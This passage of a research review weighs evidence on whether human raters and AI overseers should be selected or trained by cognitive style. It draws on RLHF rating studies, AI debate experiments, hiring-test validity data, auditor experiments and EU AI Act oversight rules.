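*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether a measured thinking disposition predicts how well people rate AI. The researchers gave ten people with university degrees a 20-item rationality test, covering cognitive reflection and reasoning, and grouped them by score. The participants then judged twice, in separate rounds, whether GPT-4's answers to 25 multiple-choice rationality questions were correct. They also evaluated 25 questions that GPT-4 had generated.

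| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts unchanged in the second round | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Average deviation from the expert's labels | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Since each verdict was either right or wrong, a deviation of 0.08 means high scorers agreed with the expert 92% of the time, compared with 66% for low scorers. This difference is very large, but the study provides little evidence about cognitive style.

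The test measured people's ability to solve rationality puzzles, and the rating task used the same kind of puzzle. Someone who can solve one can check GPT-4's answer by solving it themselves. The result therefore shows mainly that people who are good at these puzzles are also good at marking answers to them. An overseer reading unfamiliar reasoning often has no answer of their own to compare it with.

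The higher accuracy also partly explains the higher consistency. Someone who is right 92% of the time, independently in each round, will repeat a verdict about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). The same calculation gives 55% for the low scorers, but they repeated only 45% of their verdicts, less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. That could be chance in such a small group, or some of them may have paid little attention.

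With ten participants, one or two unusual people could account for much of the gap. A single psychology PhD student wrote all the expert labels, so any mistake or idiosyncratic view of theirs would count against everyone who disagreed. The groups are "legal experts" and the "general population" in the results but are based on test scores in the method, so it is also unclear whom the study compared. Alsagheer and colleagues still recommend screening raters before they start.

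### Judges who question an AI

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model and could change their answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

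Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always copying the model's direct answer. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

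Recchia and colleagues also tested participants' reasoning. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (r = .25) and with the ability to judge syllogisms (r = .15), but not with scores on a version of the cognitive reflection test, which is meant to measure the habit of stopping to check a tempting answer. None of the three was a significant predictor in the regressions. These results offer slight evidence that ability matters and none that this habit does.

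A null result means little here because a score based on four questions depends mostly on luck. The table shows how the number of judgements per person affects a study of need for closure, measured with the 15-item scale. It assumes that people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and has a true correlation of .30 with need for closure.

| Judgements per person | Reliability of accuracy score | Expected r | People needed |
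|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .05 | .06 | about 2,200 |
| 4 | .16 | .11 | about 620 |
| 15 | .42 | .18 | about 240 |
| 50 | .70 | .23 | about 140 |

On these assumptions, a study like Recchia and colleagues' would detect the relationship only about a third of the time. Because the score is so noisy, an observed correlation of .25 could also reflect quite a strong link between numeracy and good judgement, unless the correlation was partly due to chance.

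The conversations give a better idea of what successful judges did. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model happened to support the right answer during the chat. Cognitive style might influence how persistently a judge questions the model, but that persistence could equally come from skill or from taking the task seriously.

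Overseers' knowledge also matters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Prior beliefs and debates between AIs

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The usual comparison is a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried both methods with 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after hearing a single adviser.

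Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. Only the first advantage was statistically significant, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .13), so it is uncertain whether debate helps one group more.

The published results for the single adviser are also enough to calculate each group's sensitivity and criterion (c). Here, a hit means rejecting a wrong claim by the adviser, and a higher c again means more leniency.

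| Judges' prior views | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 0.52 | +0.83 |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | 0.83 | +0.49 |

The sceptics rejected the adviser's claims more readily. Their advantage in sensitivity could easily be chance, since the standard error on the gap is about 0.27. The gap in criterion is clearer, with a standard error of about 0.13. Both standard errors are somewhat too small because each judge took part in several sessions. So a lasting difference between people seems to have shifted their criterion, as a cognitive style might. But this was a difference in belief, and people who doubt mainstream views on COVID-19 may also distrust expert-sounding advice in general.

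When judges saw a debate, their prior views had no detectable effect on accuracy (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). Hearing both sides may have reduced their influence, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It rose from 20% to 44% for judges who began with a false general belief about the subject, and from 62% to 70% for those who began with a true one. The first group had more room to improve, and neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

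People's confidence was a useful sign of their accuracy after a debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Confidence was less informative after people heard from a single adviser. It rose from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, online research also made people more confident in an AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

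Because each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate, the experiment can't show whether confident people are better judges or whether a given person judges more accurately when they feel sure. Only the first would help an organisation choose overseers, though the second would help it decide which verdicts to check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AI debates about detective stories, judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right more often than other judges.

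### No direct test of either trait

No annotation or oversight study appears to have measured need for closure or tolerance of ambiguity in its raters or judges, though one may exist, since these literatures are large.

Some studies could add a cognitive-style questionnaire to the surveys they already give raters. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited ten online workers per language to judge how confident an AI seemed in its answers. Those working in languages other than English also completed a survey of their attitudes to AI. Tolerance of ambiguity might well affect how raters interpret a vague phrase such as "probably", and the researchers kept the disagreement between raters instead of averaging their ratings. But seven to ten usable raters per language would be far too few to test the effect of a trait.

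Researchers could use rating datasets that include Big Five scores as a rough substitute for data on need for closure. Need for closure correlates at −.50 with openness to experience, so they could check whether raters low in openness are stricter or more easily satisfied. However, the two traits share only about a quarter of their variation, so finding or not finding a link with openness would not settle whether there is one with need for closure.

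Debate and adviser experiments are more promising because they already record what judges think before the judges hear the AI's case. Researchers could therefore look for the pattern from the persuasion experiments described earlier. Compared with low scorers, people high in need for closure should move further towards a single adviser's claim if they have no firm initial answer, but less far if they start out confident. To test this, researchers would only need judges to complete the 15-item scale beforehand and to each decide enough cases to distinguish a lasting tendency from chance.

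## Whether to select or train overseers by cognitive style

Organisations could cheaply screen applicants for overseer jobs with a questionnaire such as the 15-item need for closure scale, which takes a few minutes. Even a small improvement in judgement could be worthwhile, because raters' mistakes can carry over into the finished model. Alsagheer and colleagues recommended screening raters after a study of only ten people. A sounder decision would depend on how much screening improves individual judgements, how it affects overseers who work as a group, and whether training could achieve the same.

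### What a screening test would gain

Personnel psychologists estimate the benefit of a hiring test with a simple formula:

expected gain = validity × mean standard score of the people hired

A test's validity is the correlation between people's scores and how well they later do the job. A standard score is how many standard deviations someone's score is above the applicants' average. If scores follow a normal curve and an organisation hires the top 20% of applicants, the people it hires have a mean standard score of 1.40.

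Nobody has measured how well a need for closure scale predicts performance in AI oversight, so any validity figure is an assumption. If the scale's validity were .15, the people hired would judge 0.21 standard deviations better than the average applicant. A good practical test might reach a validity of .40, which would increase the gain to 0.56 standard deviations. If applicants' true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example, people hired using the scale would average about 72%, and those hired using the practical test nearly 76%.

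With an extra two percentage points of accuracy, a rater who judges 10,000 items would make about 200 fewer mistakes. But to get that gain, the organisation needs five applicants for every post. If it can reject only half of them, the mean standard score of those hired falls to 0.80, and the gain from the trait scale falls to 0.12 standard deviations.

The calculation also assumes that the organisation knows whether to prefer high or low scorers. Research on need for closure supports predictions in both directions, and the answer may differ between novices and specialists. Suppose there is a 60% chance that low scorers judge better and a 40% chance that high scorers do, with a correlation of .15 either way. The expected validity of choosing low scorers is then 0.6 × .15 − 0.4 × .15, or .03, and the expected gain is 0.04 standard deviations. If the trait affects only the criterion, screening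 would not raise sensitivity.

### Questionnaires compared with work samples

The most useful figures on hiring tests come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which summarises meta-analyses of how well different methods predict overall job performance. Earlier summaries had adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for employers having hired only high scorers, which narrows the range of scores. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers took these adjustments from studies of applicants and wrongly applied them to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total and in which the narrowing is usually small. Their revised estimates, which also use newer data for some methods, are mostly lower. The correlation for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, fell from .54 to .33.

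The table gives the revised averages and the gain from hiring the top 20%, which is calculated from those averages. Validity varies between workplaces, so the third column shows the value it should exceed in about 90% of them.

| Method | Mean validity | Exceeded in about 90% of settings | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .18 | 0.59 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .23 | 0.56 |
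| Work sample | .33 | .21 | 0.46 |
| General mental ability test | .31 | .13 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .21 | .02 | 0.29 |
| Openness questionnaire | .06 | −.03 | 0.08 |

A newer estimate for mental ability tests is even lower, at .23. Sackett and colleagues conclude that samples of the behaviour a job requires tend to predict performance better than indirect signs, such as personality traits.

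The summary doesn't cover need for closure or tolerance of ambiguity. Openness is the listed trait most closely related to need for closure, and its validity of .06 suggests that .15 may be optimistic. Its validity rises to .12 when the questions concern behaviour at work rather than life in general. But judging unfamiliar reasoning is a narrower task than a whole job, and a trait closely matched to that task might predict performance on it better.

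A work sample for overseers could contain reasoning traces that are sound but look strange, and others that are flawed but look ordinary. Even a short one should compare well with a questionnaire. In the earlier example, a score based on four judgements had a reliability of only .16. But if the test cases are like those in the job, the correlation between the score and true accuracy is the square root of the reliability, which is .40. With fifteen judgements the correlation would be .65, and with fifty it would be .84. These are upper limits, because real work is never exactly like the test, but they show that a direct measure needs few judgements to exceed an assumed validity of .15.

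Once an organisation has a good work-sample test, the questionnaire adds little. If the work sample has a validity of .40, the questionnaire has a validity of .15 and the two are uncorrelated, the best combination has a validity of √(.40² + .15²), or .43. Adding the questionnaire then raises the gain from hiring the top 20% of applicants from 0.56 to 0.60 standard deviations.

Work samples have limits for AI oversight because they require cases with known answers, and a case that experts can settle may be unlike the reasoning traces that nobody can follow. Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after being hired. An organisation could teach complete beginners the basics before testing them.

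A situational judgement test, which asks people how they would evaluate or handle problems at work, is cheaper to write. *The validity of single response situational judgment tests* (2025) reports a correlation of .20 with job performance for a short version, after correction. However, most of those studies were done in laboratories, where participants had little at stake. A meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*, found that the validity of personality questionnaires also depends on the setting. A correlation between need for closure and judgement in research volunteers might therefore not hold among job applicants.

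### When better raters make a worse panel

Developers often combine several raters' scores, and what improves each rater can harm the group. If k raters score an item and the developer averages their scores, the average has the following error variance:

error variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r) / k)

Here v is the error variance of a single rater and r is the correlation between two raters' errors. Adding raters shrinks the part of the error that differs between them but can't remove mistakes they all share.

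Suppose five raters each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at .2. The error variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.8/5, or 0.36. Now suppose a screening test selects five raters whose individual error variances are 10% lower, but who think alike, so their errors correlate at .5. The error variance of their average is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5/5), or 0.54, which is 50% higher than the first panel's even though each rater is more accurate.

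| Number of raters | Before screening (v = 1, r = .2) | After screening (v = 0.9, r = .5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.45 |

With five raters, a rise in the correlation between them from .2 to .25 is enough to cancel the whole benefit of screening. Screening is safer for a monitor who works alone, because there are no other raters to correlate with.

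Selecting overseers with a trait questionnaire probably wouldn't raise the correlation between their errors to .5. Suppose need for closure correlates at .15 with how leniently people judge. A panel drawn from the top or bottom 20% of scorers would then share a bias of about 0.21 standard deviations, which would raise the correlation between their errors by only about .04. If screening had no offsetting benefit, the error variance of five raters' average would rise from 0.36 to about 0.40.

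Selecting people for their agreement with the developer could have a much larger effect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. The company tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This may remove careless people, but it also favours those who share the researchers' blind spots.

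Mixing cognitive styles might help by balancing lenient and strict raters. In the earlier invented example, auditor A flags 60% of flawed traces and 10% of sound ones, while the quicker auditor B flags 85% and 30%. If their mistakes are independent and the organisation investigates anything either auditor flags, together they catch 94% of flawed traces and wrongly flag 37% of sound ones. Their combined sensitivity (d′) is 1.89, compared with about 1.5 for each alone.

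However, two auditors who both judge like A would do almost as well if their mistakes were independent. They would catch 84% of the flawed traces and wrongly flag 19% of the sound ones, for a d′ of 1.87. The improvement therefore comes from the independence of their mistakes, and nobody has shown that mixing cognitive styles makes overseers' mistakes more independent. A mixed panel could also include people who are worse at the task. Organisations can instead give overseers the same test cases and group people who miss different flaws.

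### Forecasters chosen by their results

One of the largest tests of selecting and training people for good judgement was a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections and military clashes. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and tested their volunteers' ability and thinking style.

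Volunteers who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking tended to forecast more accurately, but the relationship was weak, so open-mindedness explains at most part of why some people did well. Intelligence and how often people updated their forecasts were better predictors. The project selected its elite teams of "superforecasters" by work sample. Each year it chose the 2% or so with the best forecasting records, and these people generally stayed ahead the following year.

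Training helped too. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of instruction in reasoning about probabilities, which improved accuracy by roughly 10%. An employer could give such a course to everyone it hires, whatever their cognitive style.

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but an overseer who approves a strange reasoning trace may never learn whether it was sound. To select or train overseers the way forecasters are selected and trained, an organisation would need to mix cases with known answers into their ordinary work and tell them how they did.

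### Scepticism scales in auditing

Kathy Hurtt's professional scepticism scale is a trait questionnaire for financial auditors. Among other characteristics, it measures willingness to suspend judgement, which is nearly the opposite of need for closure. Ennar and Damak-Ayadi (2024) gave the scale to 127 auditors in Tunisia, who then assessed a case in which the client's internal controls posed either a low or a high risk. Auditors with higher scores were more doubtful of the client's explanation and rated the risk of fraud higher. Auditors in the high-risk condition also made more sceptical judgements.

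Ennar and Damak-Ayadi suggest that firms consider scepticism when they assign people to teams. But they found only that sceptical people judge more sceptically, not that they judge more accurately. In signal detection terms, the scepticism scale may predict only the criterion, which is how readily an auditor doubts a client, so sceptical auditors may also doubt honest clients more often. A firm that wanted more scepticism on a risky audit could tell the team about the risk, since the auditors in the experiment also responded to information about risk.

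### How auditors use evidence from AI

Auditors also increasingly must weigh evidence from AI systems, and how a firm presents that evidence can affect how much they use it. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) tested this with 98 audit managers who averaged about seven years' experience. An imaginary insurance company had set aside $560 million for future claims, while the audit firm's own specialist estimated that it needed $588 million. The managers decided how much of the $28 million difference the client should correct.

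The specialist was either a group of people or an AI system, and both reached the same conclusions. Some managers read only a brief outline of its method and assumptions. Others also read the specific factors behind its forecast of how much people would travel, which affects the number of car accidents. The table gives the average correction they proposed.

| Explanation | Human specialist | AI specialist |
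|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.20 million | $12.76 million |
| Detailed | $15.74 million | $16.66 million |

The managers gave the AI's evidence much less weight than the same evidence from people when the explanation was brief, but the gap disappeared when it was detailed. Commerford and Holman conclude that detail lets auditors judge the evidence itself instead of relying on its source.

The result is uncertain. The gap changed by about $7.4 million, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −$1.2 million to $15.9 million. The increase for the AI specialist, taken alone, is also uncertain, with a p-value of .10 in a one-sided test, or .20 in the usual two-sided test. The study also can't show whether it was correct to use the AI's evidence more, because the imaginary company's future claims have no known value.

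Even so, the experiment suggests a limit on what selection could achieve, because even someone who enjoys hard thinking can't do much of it with a brief outline. The managers' stated views were also a poor guide to their decisions, since they rated the AI, if anything, slightly higher than the human group as an approved source of evidence (6.18 versus 5.72 out of 7, p = .09).

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier experiment with 170 less senior auditors, suggests that resistance to AI evidence depends on what the evidence contradicts. In the experiment, a bank's estimate of its loan losses conflicted with one from the audit firm's specialist, which was either an AI system or a human. Auditors discounted the AI's evidence more than the human's when the bank had reached its estimate by a uniform, well-defined process, but not when it had relied on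 its loan officers' judgement. An overseer might likewise resist an unfamiliar AI argument mainly when a tidy conventional one is available, whether or not they dislike ambiguity.

Auditors may also reject AI evidence because it makes them feel inadequate. *Study*, a University of Illinois news article (Moone, 2026), describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about a weakness discounted good AI-supported advice more heavily. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. The researchers infer that many auditors may already feel inadequate in workplaces that emphasise AI skills.

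Writing about one's strengths takes little time and could be an alternative to rejecting applicants. But Moone gives no effect sizes and describes only high-quality advice. If the exercise also makes auditors accept bad advice more readily, it would replace underreliance with overreliance. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some wrong advice.

### Changing what evaluators believe

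People's verdicts also depend on what they believe an AI system can do. For example, someone might compare two videos of a self-driving car, one taking a short road along a cliff and the other a longer, safer road. They might prefer the short road if they believe the car drives perfectly, but would prefer the long one if they expect mistakes. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether a simple intervention could change such preferences.

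Participants saw a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Those who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen it drive well (p = .015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for caution about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

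Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear which video changed people's minds. The analysis also used only 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues excluded people partly for insufficient confidence on two test questions asked after the videos. If the videos affected confidence, they may also have affected who was excluded, and so made the remaining groups differ.

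Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm a false belief can do in a simplified setting:

performance after training ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is how far the evaluator's belief about one action's value is from the ideal belief, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the system gives to later rewards. With a γ of .9, the loss is at most ten times δ. This is a worst case and doesn't predict the typical loss.

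The ideal belief for an overseer is the one that leads to the best trained system, and it isn't always accurate. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid bordered by cliffs, using artificial evaluators who held different beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. Accurate beliefs produced the best performance at three of the four levels of randomness. But at the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with evaluators who believed it never moved at random.

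A similar briefing might help with unfamiliar reasoning. Overseers who have seen that capable models often skip easy steps may stop treating every gap as a sign of deception. But the briefing could also make them miss real deception, so it would need examples of both harmless and deceptive gaps. To match selection on a trait scale with a validity of .15, it would need to raise overseers' accuracy by about 0.21 standard deviations. The driving study and the auditing experiments can't show whether that gain is realistic, because they measured what people preferred or relied on, not whether they were right.

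### Whose judgement the developer wants

Whether screening makes sense also depends on why a developer is asking people in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three models of a rater's role:

- Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own views to cases it has no time to judge.
- Under the evidence model, they help the developer find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks.
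- Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

Screening fits the evidence model best when the question is factual. A developer checking whether a step in a proof is valid has good reason to choose people who can tell. But to find out whether the public finds an answer offensive, it needs a representative group, and removing people with a particular cognitive style would distort the result.

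The objection is stronger when raters have authority. In Roets and Van Hiel's data, need for closure correlated at .57 with right-wing authoritarianism. If that correlation holds among applicants, a developer that selects raters for low need for closure would also be selecting them by political outlook. Hiring only the 20% who score lowest on need for closure would produce a panel whose average authoritarianism is about 0.8 standard deviations below the applicants' average, which is lower than the scores of nearly 80% of applicants.

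The reason to screen is different under the extension model. A developer that wants its own views applied should choose people who reproduce them, and need for closure matters only if it affects how well they do so. InstructGPT's agreement test was reasonable under this model, despite the risk of shared mistakes. Problems arise when a company screens raters for agreement and then presents their verdicts as independent or as the public's view. Coyne warns that this can make the company seem less responsible for its system's behaviour than it is.

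Coyne recommends splitting rating work into separate questions, each with different raters. A screened panel could check whether a strange trace is logically sound, while a representative panel decides whether the behaviour it led to was acceptable. The questions also need separate instructions, because raters have to give evidence for "Is this step correct?" and make a decision on "Should the system be allowed to do this?"

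### Fairness to applicants

An employer who uses a weak test will turn away many good applicants. With a validity of .15, about 45% of the people in the bottom half of the trait scores would be better judges than the typical applicant, compared with 50% if the employer rejected people at random. With a validity of .40, the figure would be 37%. Applicants can also prepare for a work sample or a knowledge test, as Sackett and colleagues point out, but they can't readily change a stable trait.

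Work samples also raise a fairness problem. In the data Sackett and colleagues summarise, White applicants scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on work samples. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a cut-off that 20% of White applicants pass would be passed by only about 7% of Black applicants. For structured interviews the gap is 0.23, so about 14% of Black applicants would pass the equivalent cut-off, and for openness questionnaires it is 0.10. These averages come from many kinds of jobs, so an organisation would have to check the gap on its own test.

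Trait questionnaires may disadvantage people with anxiety disorders and autistic people. Both groups score higher on average on intolerance of uncertainty, and the scales for need for closure and tolerance of ambiguity contain similar statements about discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations. An applicant might agree with these statements and still judge reasoning traces well.

Employers could face legal problems as a result. The EU's Employment Equality Directive prohibits hiring criteria that put disabled people at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A questionnaire with no demonstrated link to the job would be hard to justify. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations before a job offer. In 2005 a federal appeals court found that a company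 had violated the act by giving employees seeking promotion the MMPI, a personality test clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. Need for closure scales don't diagnose anything, but a measure of intolerance of uncertainty developed for research on anxiety would be riskier.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act doesn't require overseers to have any particular cognitive style. The European Commission's *Article 14*, its online text of the rule on human oversight, sets out what high-risk systems must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

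- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 14 explicitly mentions overreliance but not underreliance. Training based only on its wording could teach people to distrust AI output in general. They would then catch more of the flawed traces but also reject more of the sound ones. Article 14 also requires that overseers can interpret output correctly, so organisations have good reason to include examples of strange but correct reasoning in training.

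Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This safeguard is much weaker if the two people tend to make the same mistakes, and Article 14 doesn't require organisations to check for that.

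The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A work sample would be much better evidence of competence than a low score on need for closure. The duty applies to oversight of systems in use, so it doesn't directly cover raters who produce training data or auditors who test a model before release.

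These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The same reform weakened a duty that already applies. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty wouldn't suit every company and would burden smaller ones in particular. The weaker duty doesn't by itself ensure that staff can judge an unfamiliar trace.

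An employer that uses AI to screen overseers may take on further duties. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a law firm's summary of the reform, gives employment as an example of an area covered by Annex III. Software that predicts applicants' tolerance of ambiguity from their written answers could therefore count as a high-risk system, and would itself need competent human overseers from December 2027.
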